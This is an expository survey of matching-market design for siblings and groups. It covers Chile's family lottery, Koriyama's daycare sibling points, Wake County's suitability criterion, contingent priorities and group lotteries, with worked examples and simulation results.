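Without a restriction on preferences, a stable matching may not exist. In Correa and colleagues' example, two schools each have one seat in each of two grades, and two families each have a child in both grades. One family wants its children together and the other wants them apart. Both schools favour the first family's child in the higher grade and the second family's child in the lower grade. If the first family moves its older child to join the younger one, the second family's children also end up together. The second family then moves its younger child to the other school, which separates the first family's children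 again.

### Two children and two schools

Correa and colleagues use a small market to show how the family application and the family lottery help. Schools A and B each have one seat in a higher grade and one in a lower grade. Marta is applying to the higher grade, where her only rival is Olivia, and her brother Nico is applying to the lower grade, where his only rival is Pedro. Olivia and Pedro are only children. All four prefer A.

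If every child has a separate lottery number and the parents make no family application, Marta and Nico each have an even chance of getting A. They end up at the same school half the time.

With a family lottery, School A puts the three families in random order. If Marta and Nico's family comes first, both get A, and if it comes last, both get B. They are separated only if it comes second, so they are together two-thirds of the time.

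A family application helps when Marta loses to Olivia and goes to B. School B then moves to the top of Nico's list, and he gets the seat because Pedro wants A. With separate lottery numbers, this raises the siblings' chance of being placed together to three-quarters. With a family lottery, the chance is five-sixths, because they are separated only if Pedro's family comes first and Olivia's last.

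These calculations leave out sibling priority, which Chile also applies. If Marta gets A, Nico ranks ahead of Pedro there, whatever their lottery numbers.

| Lottery | Family application | Chance of being together without sibling priority | Chance of being together with sibling priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number per child | No | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| One number per family | No | 2/3 | 5/6 |
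| One number per child | Yes | 3/4 | 1 |
| One number per family | Yes | 5/6 | 1 |

In this market, the family lottery makes no difference once the other two rules apply. It can still matter for twins, because neither gets a final place before the other, and for grades with more sibling-priority children than seats.

The procedure isn't strategy-proof, because parents can sometimes use the older child's list to help the younger one. Suppose Marta's favourite is now a third school, C, which has no seat in Nico's grade, and Nico wants A. Another family has a daughter, Lucía, in Marta's grade and a son, Mateo, in Nico's. If everyone is truthful, Marta gets C, Lucía gets A and Olivia gets B. Mateo then has sibling priority at A and takes the seat Nico wanted.

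Suppose Marta's parents falsely put A at the top of her list. She takes A from Lucía, Lucía takes B from Olivia, and Olivia takes A from Marta, who goes to C after all. Mateo follows his sister to B, and Nico gets A. The lie works only with the right lottery order at each school, which parents can't know in advance because the clearinghouse holds the lotteries after they have submitted their lists. Correa and colleagues also argue that the opportunity for such gains vanishes in a large market, where one family's list hardly affects who gets in.

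### The 2018 round and the system since

The 2018 admissions process covered every region except Santiago, and its main round included 274,990 pupils and 6,421 schools. Parents made 10,301 family applications for 21,424 children. In 65.3% of these applications, all the children got places at the same school. In another 3%, at least two but not all of the children were placed together. The other 3,269 families had no two children at the same school.

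Parents' lists explain some of these failures. Among families with two applicants, 38.5% succeeded if the children's lists had one school in common, 69.8% if they had two, and about 72% if they had three or more. The success rate was 77.8% for pairs in the same grade and 62.2% for pairs in different grades.

To measure the effect of each rule, Correa and colleagues reran the main round 10,000 times for each combination of rules, with new lottery draws each time. The table gives the average share of family applications in which all the siblings were placed together.

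| | Older child's school moves to the top | Lists stay as submitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lottery number per family | 65.5% | 57.3% |
| One lottery number per child | 61.6% | 52.9% |

Moving the older child's school up the list raised the success rate about twice as much as the family lottery did. Together they raised it by 12.6 percentage points, or about 1,300 families. The simulations may overstate this gain because they keep parents' lists fixed. Without the option of a family application, some parents would probably have made their children's lists more alike.

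Starting with the youngest grade instead of the oldest gave the same success rate, 65.5%. The order therefore affects whose preferences decide where siblings go more than it affects how many stay together.

The clearinghouse has covered the whole country since 2020, and siblings still come first in the legal priority order. Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026), in *Overlapping Reserves Without a Common Priority*, reconstructed the clearinghouse's procedure for the nine rounds from 2017 to 2025 and reproduced all 3,795,168 published assignments. They propose keeping sibling priority but changing how schools fill the seats reserved for disadvantaged and high-achieving pupils. Their mechanism is strategy-proof within a grade if sibling priorities are fixed, so it doesn't rule out gains across grades like the one Marta's parents made.

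Applications for the 2027 school year ran under the existing system from 4 to 27 August 2026, according to El Mostrador's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar 2027* (2026), while Congress was considering a bill to change it. La Prensa Austral's *Cámara de Diputados aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Deputies passed the bill by 111 votes to 28. Under the bill, oversubscribed schools could fill some of their places by their own criteria before the lottery, which would leave fewer places to assign by family lottery. The Senate's education committee approved the bill in general in October and sent it to the full Senate, according to Carmona's *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso* (2026).

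### What Japanese parents can ask for

In Japan, a child's daycare score depends on circumstances such as the parents' working hours and health. Having a sibling at a centre adds points, but a child without one there can still rank higher if their basic score is high enough. In Chile, sibling priority puts a child ahead of everyone without it.

Chile's procedure always favours the older child's preferences, but Japanese parents can choose among several patterns. In Koriyama, they rank up to ten centres for each child and state whether all the children who get places must go to the same centre, and whether the city may place some of the children and not others.

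Suppose two siblings both rank centre A first and B second. The software turns the parents' answers into a ranking of pairs. Each pair lists the older child's centre first, and a dash marks a child without a new place.

| Must they share a centre? | Must all get places? | Resulting ranking | Share of children, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | AA, BB | 54.2% |
| Yes | No | AA, BB, A–, –A, B–, –B | 19.1% |
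| No | Yes | AA, BB, AB, BA | 10.5% |
| No | No | AA, BB, AB, BA, A–, –A, B–, –B | 16.2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the children who applied with a sibling had parents who would not accept places at two different centres. Most of these parents would rather have no new places than a place for only one child.

The software ranks acceptable combinations by the number of children placed, then by the number placed together at one centre. If combinations are still tied, it multiplies the positions of the centres on the children's lists and ranks the smaller product higher. It breaks any remaining tie using the older child's ranking.

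This rule can produce an order the parents didn't intend. If the older child ranks the centres A, B, C and the younger one C, B, A, the product of the ranks is 3 if both go to A or both go to C, and 4 if both go to B. The software therefore puts B last, although it is the obvious compromise. Parents who accept two different centres also can't use the two questions to say that they prefer one child at A and the other at B to both at B. They can explain such wishes in a free-text box, but only two of the 128 two-child households in the 2025 analysis asked for an ordering that the standard answers couldn't express.

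Other municipalities let parents write their own ranking of combinations. Sun, Takenami and colleagues (2023) report in *Daycare Matching in Japan* that families often do this when none of the standard patterns fits.

### Stability when siblings can use each other's seats

Sun and colleagues define stability for whole families. Take a family and a combination of centres that it prefers to what it has. For each centre in the combination, let *k* be the number of the family's children who would go there and *q* the number of places, treating each age group at a centre as a separate centre. Let *r* be the number of children from other families who have places there and rank above at least one of those *k* children. The family and the centres form a blocking coalition if

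*r* ≤ *q* − *k* at every centre in the combination.

The count *r* excludes the family's own children, so one child can take a seat that a sibling gives up, as in the theorem on large sibling markets. If two siblings are each at the centre their parents wanted for the other, and both centres are full, the family can therefore block the matching by swapping them. The same matching can count as stable under Correa and colleagues' definition, which considers one child's move at a time.

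When twins want the same centre, *r* includes every child who ranks above either of them, so the lower-ranked twin determines whether they get in. As a result, there may be no stable matching. In Sun and colleagues' example, centre 1 has two places and centre 2 has one. The twins will accept only centre 1, and only together. Two only children, Ken and Yui, also apply. Ken prefers centre 2 and Yui prefers centre 1, but each would accept either. Centre 1 ranks one twin first, then Ken, then the other twin, then Yui. Centre 2 ranks Yui above Ken.

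If the twins are at centre 1 and Ken is at centre 2, Yui can take Ken's place. Ken then applies to centre 1, where he outranks the second twin, and both twins leave. Yui moves into the free place at centre 1, and Ken goes back to centre 2. The twins can now displace Yui, and the cycle starts again. The cycle depends on Ken ranking between the twins, which can happen if a municipality gives one twin extra points, such as for a disability.

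Sun and colleagues tested an integer program that searches for the stable matching that places the most children. It found a stable matching in all five data sets, which came from three municipalities. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the theorem that stable matchings are likely in large sibling markets where the centres rank children in similar orders.

### Koriyama's extra points

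Until 2023, a child in Koriyama with two full-time working parents, one of them on parental leave, typically had 430 points. A child with a sibling already in daycare got 25 more. Siblings who applied together got no extra points, so their parents had to seek two places with the same scores other families used to seek one.

The city asked for advice on how many points siblings should get, and *Daycare Matching with Siblings* simulated a range of options. The city chose 160 points for both groups of siblings, starting with admissions in 2024. Siblings of the same age who applied together got 200. A score of 430, typical for a child without siblings, fell from the 57th percentile of applicant households in 2023 to the 39th in 2024.

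Results from before and after the reform are hard to compare. Among children applying together, 62% got places at the same centre as their siblings in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. Vacant places fell by almost a fifth in 2024, which may have hidden an improvement. The city also changed its software in 2025, so the rise that year could have more than one cause.

The study therefore estimates what parents want from the 2025 match and then simulates the same year under the old points. For two children at centres *d* and *d*′, a family's welfare in the model is

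*u*(*d*) + *u*′(*d*′) − κ × distance − Γ + a random term.

Here *u* and *u*′ are the values of the two places before accounting for travel, κ is the value lost per kilometre, and Γ is a fixed loss that applies only if the centres are different. The distance is the length of the shorter of the two routes from home through both centres.

If the matching is stable, each family has the best combination of places that its children's scores allow. The researchers can work out which combinations the scores allowed and treat the match as the family's choice among them. But parents whose children are at the same centre may dislike using two centres, or may simply like that centre. The submitted lists and the answers about sharing a centre help to distinguish these explanations. For instance, parents who would rather take no new places than use two particular centres show that they strongly dislike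 separating their children.

The estimates are 0.981 for κ and 4.526 for Γ, so separating siblings is as bad for a household as 4.61 km of commuting, on top of any distance the separation adds. The average commute in the data is 2.27 km. The 4.61 km estimate is for a household where the mother has no job and neither parent is on leave. For a household with an employed mother and nobody on leave, the estimate is about 4.0 km, though the difference could be due to chance. Allowing only for uncertainty in Γ, a 95% interval for the 4.61 km estimate runs from about 2 to 7 km.

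The researchers suggest that this fixed burden comes from dealing with two sets of events, supplies and daily paperwork. A parent in another city, Kawasaki, complained about this in a public consultation.

### Who gained and who lost

The study measures welfare in kilometres of commuting and compares the actual 2025 match with the simulated match under the old points.

| Households | Number | Average change | Total change |
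| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applying for two children | 128 | +1.214 km | +155 km |
| Applying for one child, with a sibling enrolled | 211 | −0.147 km | −31 km |
| Applying for a child without siblings | 934 | −0.089 km | −83 km |
| All | 1,273 | +0.032 km | +41 km |

Little of the gain came from bringing separated siblings together. For families applying for two children, less separation contributed 0.039 km of the 1.214 km gain, while better or additional places contributed 1.130 km. Most of these parents had already refused to use two centres, so the old rules had more often left their children without places, or at less preferred centres, than split them up. The ten households that got a place for an additional child account for over 40% of the group's total gain, so a few different results could change the average considerably.

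The reform left families with a child already enrolled slightly worse off. Their bonus rose from 25 points to 160, but they no longer ranked ahead of otherwise similar families applying for two children.

The researchers also estimated a standard model that treats each child as a separate applicant. Under this model, the estimated gain for families applying for two children was 0.883 km, about 27% lower, partly because the model can't include the harm of separating siblings. The model also underestimated how much parents dislike travel, because some will travel further to keep their children together.

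All these figures depend on the 2025 match being stable for parents' true preferences, not only for the lists they submitted. The simulation also assumes that parents would have submitted the same lists under the old points. Some might not have, because the mechanism isn't guaranteed to be strategy-proof, although the city publishes little that would help parents work out how to gain by misreporting their preferences.

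Two of the study's three authors work for CyberAgent, which supplies Koriyama's matching software. *Daycare Matching in Japan* has five authors, four of whom worked for CyberAgent. The Koriyama study compares two sets of points, so it doesn't test the software against a competitor's. But its authors also advised the city on the reform they evaluate, and the data are confidential, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

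### The objection from one-child families

Points for siblings move other children down the queue. In the Koriyama simulation, 17 households applying for a child without siblings lost a place because of the reform and eight gained one. A parent with one child may need daycare just as much to work, and can't do anything to qualify for the bonus. *Daycare Matching with Siblings* reports that England's national admissions watchdog warned in 2013 that giving siblings top priority at schools could disadvantage first-born children. Unlike parents of an only child, a first-born's parents may benefit later, when a second child applies.

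The usual reply is that equal points don't give families equal chances. Parents who need two places at one centre can fail if either child is turned down, and having children at different centres is hard on the parents. Koriyama's records support this. In 2023, 69% of children applying with a sibling got a place, compared with 77% of children without siblings. In 2022 the figures were 45% and 68%.

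By 2025, however, the positions had reversed, and 87% of children applying with a sibling got places, compared with 78% of those without. The reply justifies removing a disadvantage, but not giving siblings a better chance of a place than other children. Koriyama's bonus applies at every centre, so it also helps parents get a more popular centre, whether or not their children would otherwise have been separated.

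In the simulations, average welfare was highest when children applying together got 345 points and those with a sibling enrolled got 370. Compared with 160 points for each group, this would raise the share of children applying together who get places at the same centre from 76.6% to 85.2%. The share of children without siblings who get a place would fall from 77.1% to 75.6%, compared with 78.5% under the old points. In an average, a kilometre saved by one family offsets a kilometre lost by another, but one-child families have no particular reason to accept that exchange.

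A narrower rule, based on contingent priorities, would give siblings an advantage only at a centre where they could be together. Chile's family lottery affects other families even less. If no family has two children in the same grade, giving siblings the same lottery number doesn't change any child's chances within a grade and only makes siblings more likely to succeed or fail together. In Correa and colleagues' simulations, which did include siblings in the same grade, 59.2% of all pupils got their first choice with a family lottery and 59.1% with separate numbers. In both cases, 8.9% were left without a place.

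## Fairness criteria designed for siblings, tested on admission records

Some school districts promise that siblings will attend the same school, rather than only giving them extra priority. Under Wake County's policy, a magnet school admits either both siblings who apply together or neither. Dur and colleagues, who have helped design and run the county's assignment since 2015, argue that justified envy is the wrong test of fairness once a district has made this promise.

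Suppose a school has one free seat in fifth grade and one in second. Ivy is applying to fifth grade and her brother Jude to second. Ivy ranks above Omar, the other fifth-grade applicant, but Jude ranks below Lena in second grade. If Omar and Lena get the seats, Ivy has justified envy of Omar. But the school can't give Ivy his seat, because it would also have to admit Jude, and Lena has a better claim to the second-grade seat.

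Now suppose Omar never applied, and Ivy and Jude have the two seats. This time Lena has justified envy of Jude. But if she replaces him, Ivy has to leave too, and her fifth-grade seat stays empty because nobody else wants it. Dur and colleagues reject such complaints because districts want to fill their seats.

### Which groups can object

Their alternative to justified envy is called suitability. A group of applicants who all prefer a school to their current placement can block a matching if it meets three conditions:

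- The group consists of complete families, and so do the pupils it would replace.
- For each pupil who would leave, a different member of the group is applying to the same grade and has higher priority there.
- Any other members of the group fit into free seats.

A matching is suitable if no group can block it. If nobody has siblings, suitability is the same as having no justified envy and no wasted seats.

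Lena can't displace Ivy and Jude by herself, but she could with a fifth-grader who ranks above Ivy, even one she has never met. Ivy and Jude can displace two only children, or another pair of siblings, if each outranks the child in their own grade.

Several matchings can be suitable, and they can place different numbers of children. When only Ivy, Jude and Lena apply, admitting the siblings is suitable, but so is admitting Lena alone, because Jude ranks below her. If two pairs of siblings compete for the same seats and each pair has the higher-ranked child in one grade, neither pair can displace the other. Giving the seats to either pair is then suitable, so no suitable matching is best for every family.

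### Sequential Deferred Acceptance

Dur and colleagues proved that a suitable matching always exists if no family has twins or more than two children applying. Their proof is an algorithm, Sequential Deferred Acceptance, which runs deferred acceptance one grade at a time and reserves seats for siblings.

In a small example, Ivy and Jude are siblings, and so are Rosa and Tess. Omar and Lena are only children. Everyone prefers Elm School to Oak School, and both schools use the same priorities.

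| Grade | Priority order | Free seats at Elm | Free seats at Oak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth | Ivy, Rosa, Omar | 2 | 1 |
| Second | Lena, Tess, Jude | 1 | 1 |

If the district starts with fifth grade, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Ivy, Rosa and Omar apply to Elm.
2. Elm checks whether it has room for their siblings. Ivy and Rosa each have a sibling applying to second grade, where Elm has one seat, so it rejects Rosa, the lower-ranked of the two.
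3. Elm has two fifth-grade seats for the two remaining applicants, Ivy and Omar, and provisionally holds both.
4. Rosa applies to Oak, which has room for her and Tess.
5. No rejected applicant is left, so the places become final. Jude joins Ivy at Elm, and Tess joins Rosa at Oak.
6. The algorithm moves on to second grade, where Lena finds no seats left at either school.

The order in which the district fills the grades matters a lot. The table compares this result with the results when the district starts with second grade, or when it runs deferred acceptance separately in each grade and ignores siblings.

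| Method | Elm | Oak | No place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each grade separately | Ivy, Rosa, Lena | Omar, Tess | Jude |
| Sequential, fifth grade first | Ivy, Omar, Jude | Rosa, Tess | Lena |
| Sequential, second grade first | Omar, Lena | Rosa, Tess | Ivy, Jude |

Matching the grades separately splits both pairs of siblings. Both sequential matchings are suitable, but in each, a child at the top of a priority list gets no seat. That child is Lena when fifth grade goes first and Ivy when second grade goes first. Putting second grade first also leaves one of Elm's fifth-grade seats empty. A family's chances depend on the priority of the child whose grade is matched first, not on the other child's.

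The matching is suitable because later applications never remove a school's grounds for an earlier rejection. Elm rejected Rosa because Ivy, a higher-ranked fifth-grader, had a sibling who needed the only second-grade seat. Later applicants could replace Ivy only if they ranked above her and either had a sibling who needed that seat or were only children numerous enough to fill the fifth grade, and in both cases Elm would still reject Rosa.

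A school that considered all its grades at once could reject a child it later wants to admit. Suppose it turns down an only child for second grade in favour of Jude, Ivy's sibling. If a new fifth-grade applicant then displaces Ivy, Jude leaves with her, and the school wants the only child after all. Dur and colleagues proved that this can happen under any method of choosing pupils that respects both the priorities and the promise to siblings.

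Sequential Deferred Acceptance is strategy-proof. Within each grade, it runs deferred acceptance with quotas, so a school can admit no more applicants with a sibling in a given other grade than it has seats in that other grade. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez had already proved that truthful reporting is the best strategy under such quotas. A family's result becomes final when the mechanism reaches the first grade in which the family has a child applying, so later grades can't affect the family. The family also has no influence over the grades processed before that one.

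However, Dur and colleagues proved that any mechanism that is both suitable and strategy-proof must sometimes pick a matching even though another suitable matching would be better for some families and worse for none.

### One list per family, and no twins

The theorem relies on siblings submitting the same list. A family that ranks Elm above Oak does so for both children and can't say that it would accept Elm for one and Oak for the other. Couples are difficult to match because they may rank any pair of hospitals, and requiring a shared list removes most of those choices.

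Parents in Wake County can give up the promise and apply for each child separately, with different lists. The proof of strategy-proofness doesn't cover that decision. In the example where second grade goes first, neither Ivy nor Jude gets a place. Ivy would have got into Elm if their parents had applied for each child separately, so parents who would accept a place for only one child could gain by not applying as a family.

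When a family has twins who must stay together, a suitable matching may not exist. In Dur and colleagues' example, the twins will accept only one school, which has two seats in their grade. Two only children rank above them there, one with a place at a school he likes less and one with no place. These two displace the twins, which frees places elsewhere that each of the two prefers, so they leave. A third child, ranked below both twins, takes one of the empty seats, and the twins then displace that child. The third child returns to their previous school, which pushes the two only children out of their preferred places, and the cycle starts again.

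Families with three children cause a different problem, because a school may reject a family and later have room for it. For example, two families might both need the only seat in fourth grade, and the school rejects the first because the second has a higher-ranked child. If the second family's third child is applying to second grade, and that grade later turns out to be too full, the school rejects the second family too. The fourth-grade seat is then free, but the first family has already gone elsewhere.

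Neither kind of family is common in Wake County. From 2016 to 2018, 3.4% of magnet applicants had a twin, and 2.4% had more than one sibling applying to other grades at the same school.

### The Wake County records

For the 2018–19 school year, 6,994 children applied for magnet places, 1,361 of them at the same time as a sibling. Dur and colleagues ran both deferred acceptance in each grade separately and Sequential Deferred Acceptance, starting with the highest grade at each level of schooling, on these applications.

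| | Elementary | Middle | High | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with siblings | 824 | 261 | 276 | 1,361 |
| Placed with siblings, grades run separately | 266 | 182 | 173 | 621 |
| Placed with siblings, sequential method | 275 | 193 | 196 | 664 |
| Separated, grades run separately | 103 | 24 | 44 | 171 |
| Separated, sequential method | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Places causing justified envy, sequential method | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |

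All nine children whom the sequential method separated were twins, because the researchers entered twins as individual applicants. They say a district could easily change how it enters twins, although the theorem would then no longer guarantee a suitable matching.

For each of the 18 places in the last row, someone with higher priority in the same grade had justified envy of the child who got it. Most of these children were younger siblings who followed an older one into a school. The number may be low because Wake County gives siblings the same number of priority points, so pairs that each have one higher-ranked child rarely compete. Districts that rank pupils by grades or exam scores might see more such cases.

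Separations fell by 162, but the number of children placed with their siblings rose by only 43. The number of applicants with siblings who were neither placed together nor separated rose from 569 to 688. On balance, the promise more often replaced a split with a refusal for both children than with two places at one school. This matters less for magnet schools than it would for ordinary ones, because a child without a magnet place still has a regular school to attend.

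The comparison also uses an easy benchmark, because any method that keeps siblings together will separate fewer of them than one that ignores families. Dur and colleagues do not compare their method with the improvised fixes that districts use.

In every year from 2015 to 2018, Wake County had no matching that kept siblings together without justified envy, but the residency match has found a stable matching every year. Dur and colleagues point to two differences. Siblings applying together are a much larger share of applicants in Wake County than couples are in the residency match. Wake County also had only 38 schools, with an average of 30 places each, while the residency match had 3,755 programmes with an average of about six.

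Families constantly compete with each other because there are so few schools, whereas the large-market theorems for couples rely on such competition being rare. But the two records also reflect slightly different tests. A couple can block a residency matching only if hospitals would take both partners. In Wake County, Ivy's envy of Omar counts against a matching even if the school has no room for Jude, so some of the county's failures come from this test, which suitability replaces.

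### Priorities that depend on where a sibling goes

A district can also help siblings without guaranteeing them places together. Under a contingent priority, a child gets higher priority at a school only if a sibling is admitted there in the same round. Bobbio, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) present this as a way to accommodate families' joint preferences, and name New York City, New Haven, Denver and Chile among the systems that already consider siblings in their priorities.

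The rule must specify whom the second child may displace. Suppose Ivy has lottery number 5 at a school and gets a place in fifth grade. In second grade, Jude has number 8 and Lena has number 3.

Under an absolute priority, Jude can displace any child who has no sibling at the school, so he takes Lena's seat. Under a partial priority, he can displace only children whose numbers are worse than Ivy's. Lena keeps her seat because her 3 is better than Ivy's 5, but Jude would displace a child with number 6. A partial priority lets the second child use the first child's number, much as Chile's family lottery does, but only at a school that admits the first child.

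Both versions can leave a market without a stable matching, because one child's rank depends on another child's provisional place. An example with six children and two schools is enough to show this for partial priorities. The schools, Elm and Oak, each have one seat in an upper grade and one in a lower grade. Ada and Abe are siblings, and so are Mia and Max.

| Child | Grade | Schools, in order | Number at Elm | Number at Oak |
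| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | Upper | Elm | 2 | – |
| Mia | Upper | Oak, Elm | 1 | 4 |
| Uma | Upper | Oak | – | 3 |
| Abe | Lower | Elm | 4 | – |
| Kai | Lower | Elm, Oak | 3 | 1 |
| Max | Lower | Oak | – | 2 |

If Ada is at Elm, Abe can use her number there and displaces Kai. Kai then takes Max's seat at Oak. Without her brother Max there, Mia ranks behind Uma at Oak, so she applies to Elm and displaces Ada. Abe now has only his own number, so Kai takes back the seat at Elm. That lets Max return to Oak, where Mia can use his number to displace Uma. Mia therefore leaves Elm, and Ada gets her seat back.

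No matching avoids this cycle, because Ada loses the seat at Elm if she is placed there, and Mia leaves it if she is. A similar cycle arises under absolute priorities if some of these children have another sibling settled at one of the schools. Chile's current procedure avoids the problem by passing priority only from older children to younger ones, after the older child's place is final.

A clearinghouse can use an integer program to find a stable matching or prove that none exists. It can also weaken the priority, for instance by using it to place siblings together where possible without giving parents a right to joint placement. An ordinary stable matching is then always available as a fallback.

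Contingent priorities also give parents a reason to misreport. Suppose Ivy can get into either school and slightly prefers Oak, while Jude badly wants Elm and has a poor lottery number. If her parents put Elm first on her list, she gets a place there, which gives Jude the priority he needs to get in too.

In simulations on Chilean admission data, contingent priorities significantly increased both the number of siblings placed together and the number of pupils who got their first choice, compared with the current procedure. Both can increase because, under the current procedure, a family application reorders the younger child's list, so the child can end up at an older sibling's school even if their first choice was a different school that had room. A contingent priority changes the child's place in the queue without reordering the list.

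### Separating fairness from waste

Aziz and colleagues allow families of any size to rank combinations of daycare centres however they like. Some children may already have a place and want to transfer, and each centre ranks its current children above newcomers.

No rule can guarantee a stable matching for such families, so Aziz and colleagues divide the objections to a matching into two kinds. If a family could get a combination it prefers without displacing anyone, the matching is wasteful. If it could do so only by displacing at least one lower-ranked child, the matching is unfair. These two kinds cover every objection, so a matching that every family accepts is stable exactly when it is fair and non-wasteful.

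The two-hospital example also works with daycare centres if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are siblings and *s* is an only child. As before, the siblings want both places or neither, and *s* can displace *c*₂ at *h*₂ but not *c*₁ at *h*₁.

| Matching | Objection | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both places empty | The siblings take both | Wasteful |
| *s* at *h*₂ | *s* moves to the free place at *h*₁ | Wasteful |
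| *c*₁ at *h*₁, *c*₂ at *h*₂ | *s* displaces *c*₂ | Unfair |
| *s* at *h*₁ | The siblings displace *s* and take the free place at *h*₂ | Unfair |

Fairness and avoiding waste are each easy to achieve alone. Leaving both centres empty is fair, because nobody has a place for others to envy. A city can avoid waste by letting families choose in turn from the places that are left. But Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a market allows both at once is NP-complete.

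### Allowing some unfairness

One response is to require non-wastefulness but accept fewer fairness objections as valid. In the last row of the table, the siblings would take one place from *s* and one that was empty. If an objection is valid only when a family would take every new place from another family's child, the siblings have no valid objection, and the matching with *s* at *h*₁ passes.

This idea fails once there is a fourth child. Suppose another only child wants *h*₂ and ranks last there. When *s* is at *h*₁, that child must get the free place to avoid waste. The siblings' objection then counts again, because they can displace both only children. If the siblings have the places instead, *s* displaces *c*₂ as before.

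Aziz and colleagues next add a master list, a single ranking of all families. An objection now counts only if the family has the higher priority at each centre and also ranks above everyone it would displace. If nobody has a place yet, a city can satisfy this version of fairness by letting each family choose once, in the order of the master list.

It no longer holds when applicants can transfer between centres. Suppose centre 1 has one place, held by Aya, and centre 2 has two free places. Aya prefers centre 2, and Hana will accept only centre 2. Ren prefers centre 1 but would accept centre 2. Mio and Sora are siblings who will go only to centre 2, and only together. The master list ranks Ren first, then the siblings, then Aya, then Hana. Both centres follow this order, except that centre 1 favours Aya.

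If Aya transfers to centre 2, Hana can join her there and Ren can have Aya's old place, which gives all three their first choice. But Mio and Sora rank above Aya and Hana and could displace them both. Every other arrangement either wastes a place or leads to another valid objection.

Aziz and colleagues solve this with a condition they call resettlement. A family can displace others only if everyone it displaces can go back to the place they had before the round. Aya can't go back because Ren is now at centre 1, so the siblings' objection fails and the arrangement stands.

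A non-wasteful matching with this kind of fairness always exists. An algorithm finds one by starting from the existing enrolments and going down the master list, looking for a family that can improve its placement either without displacing anyone or by a displacement the rule allows. After each improvement, it sends any displaced families back to their original places and starts again from the top. It can't run forever, because each step makes one family better off and leaves the placements of everyone above it unchanged.

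But it can run for a very long time, because families lower down may repeatedly gain and lose better placements. Finding such a matching is PLS-complete. For PLS-complete problems, a computer can quickly find an improvement or confirm that none is left, but no known method always finds a solution in polynomial time.

Resettlement protects families that already have daycare better than those that don't. A higher-ranked family can displace Aya only if she has somewhere to return to. A family new to the system has no original place, so a higher-ranked family can always displace it. In the example, Mio and Sora stay at home even though they rank second on the master list and above both children at centre 2.

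### Allowing some waste

The other response is to leave a place unused if filling it would make the matching unfair. A city can start from the existing enrolments, which are fair because each centre favours the children it already has. It then makes improvements that displace nobody and keep the matching fair, until none are left. This always works and takes polynomial time.

In the market with two centres and three children, it places *s* at *h*₂ and leaves *h*₁ empty. The city has to refuse *s* the free place at *h*₁ because, if *s* took it, the siblings would have a fair claim to it. The siblings don't get the place either, because *s* has a better claim to *h*₂ than *c*₂ does. Parents in a city with a waiting list would find this hard to accept.

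| What the city insists on | Does such a matching always exist? | Difficulty of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No waste and full fairness | No | NP-hard |
| No waste, and no objection that takes every new place from another family | No | NP-hard |
| The same, counting only objections that respect the master list | Not when children transfer | NP-hard |
| No waste, and no objection that respects the master list and allows resettlement | Yes | PLS-complete |
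| Full fairness, and no waste that could be removed fairly | Yes | Polynomial time |

These are worst-case results. Aziz and colleagues leave tests on real daycare data to future work, so it isn't known how many places a city would have to leave empty under the last rule, or how long the resettlement algorithm would take.

### Who can displace whom

The criteria give different results for the families in the first example. Suppose Ivy and Jude have places at the same school, and Lena, who ranks above Jude in second grade, wants his place.

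| Criterion | Can Lena take Jude's place? |
| --- | --- |
| Justified envy | Yes |
| Suitability | Only if a fifth-grader who ranks above Ivy joins her |
| Absolute contingent priority | No |
| Partial contingent priority | Only if her lottery number also beats Ivy's |
| Full fairness, as Aziz and colleagues define it | Yes |
| Master list and resettlement | Only if her family ranks higher on the list and both siblings can return to their earlier placements |

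Aziz and colleagues' full fairness favours Lena because it depends on what she could gain and whom the school ranks below her, but not on what happens to Ivy afterwards. Suitability protects Jude because his sister Ivy would lose her seat if he lost his. That protection is easiest to defend when the district has promised to keep the siblings together. If their parents would be happy to send Ivy alone, only Jude loses a place when he is replaced.

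Under suitability, Ivy and Jude cannot take the seats held by Omar and Lena, because Jude ranks below Lena. Contingent priorities let Ivy displace Omar on her own number. Jude can then displace Lena under the absolute version, or under the partial version if Ivy's number beats Lena's. Omar and Lena, both only children, would lose their seats even though Lena ranked above Jude.

Aziz and colleagues also define a stronger form of fairness with resettlement, which settles contests between two pairs of siblings when each pair has a child who outranks one in the other. Under suitability, the pair already at the school stays. Under the stronger rule, a pair higher on the master list can take both places, as long as one of its children outranks one of the displaced pair and the displaced pair can return to its earlier placements. A non-wasteful matching that meets this standard always exists, but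 checking whether a given matching meets it is coNP-complete, so in the worst case a city might be unable to tell in a reasonable time whether a parent's complaint is valid.

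## Lotteries for couples and groups of friends

Couples and siblings often miss out on places together because only one of them ranks high enough. Some organisers use a lottery instead of ranking applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that New York City allocates affordable housing this way, and that hikers must win a permit by lottery to visit The Wave in Arizona. Park managers have no reason to prefer one hiker to another, so blocking coalitions are not a concern. The organiser still has to give everyone a fair chance and avoid giving tickets to people who can't use them.

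Arnosti and Bonet (2022), in *Lotteries for Shared Experiences*, study the simplest case, in which all tickets are identical and a group goes only if every member can. Everyone belongs to exactly one group, so the model leaves out overlapping friendships. A person succeeds if their group gets enough tickets for all its members.

### Drawing people or drawing groups

Organisers usually run an individual lottery, in which they draw people in random order and give each the number of tickets they request, or whatever is left, until the tickets run out. Broadway lotteries typically let each person request two tickets, and the lottery for permits to hike Half Dome in Yosemite lets each person request six. Applicants don't have to name their companions, so several members of a group can each enter.

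Suppose there are eight tickets and twelve people. Four are friends who will go only together, and the other eight each want to go alone. If all four friends enter and request four tickets each, they succeed if the organiser draws any of them while at least four tickets are left. They fail only if the first five names all belong to people going alone, which has a probability of

8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 ≈ 0.07.

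If only one friend entered for the group, there would be nine entrants, and the group would have a 56% chance that its friend was among the first five drawn. Entering four times raises the friends' chance to 93%. It also cuts each solo entrant's chance of a ticket from 64% to 35%, because one of the friends is likely to be drawn early and a second may then take tickets the group doesn't need.

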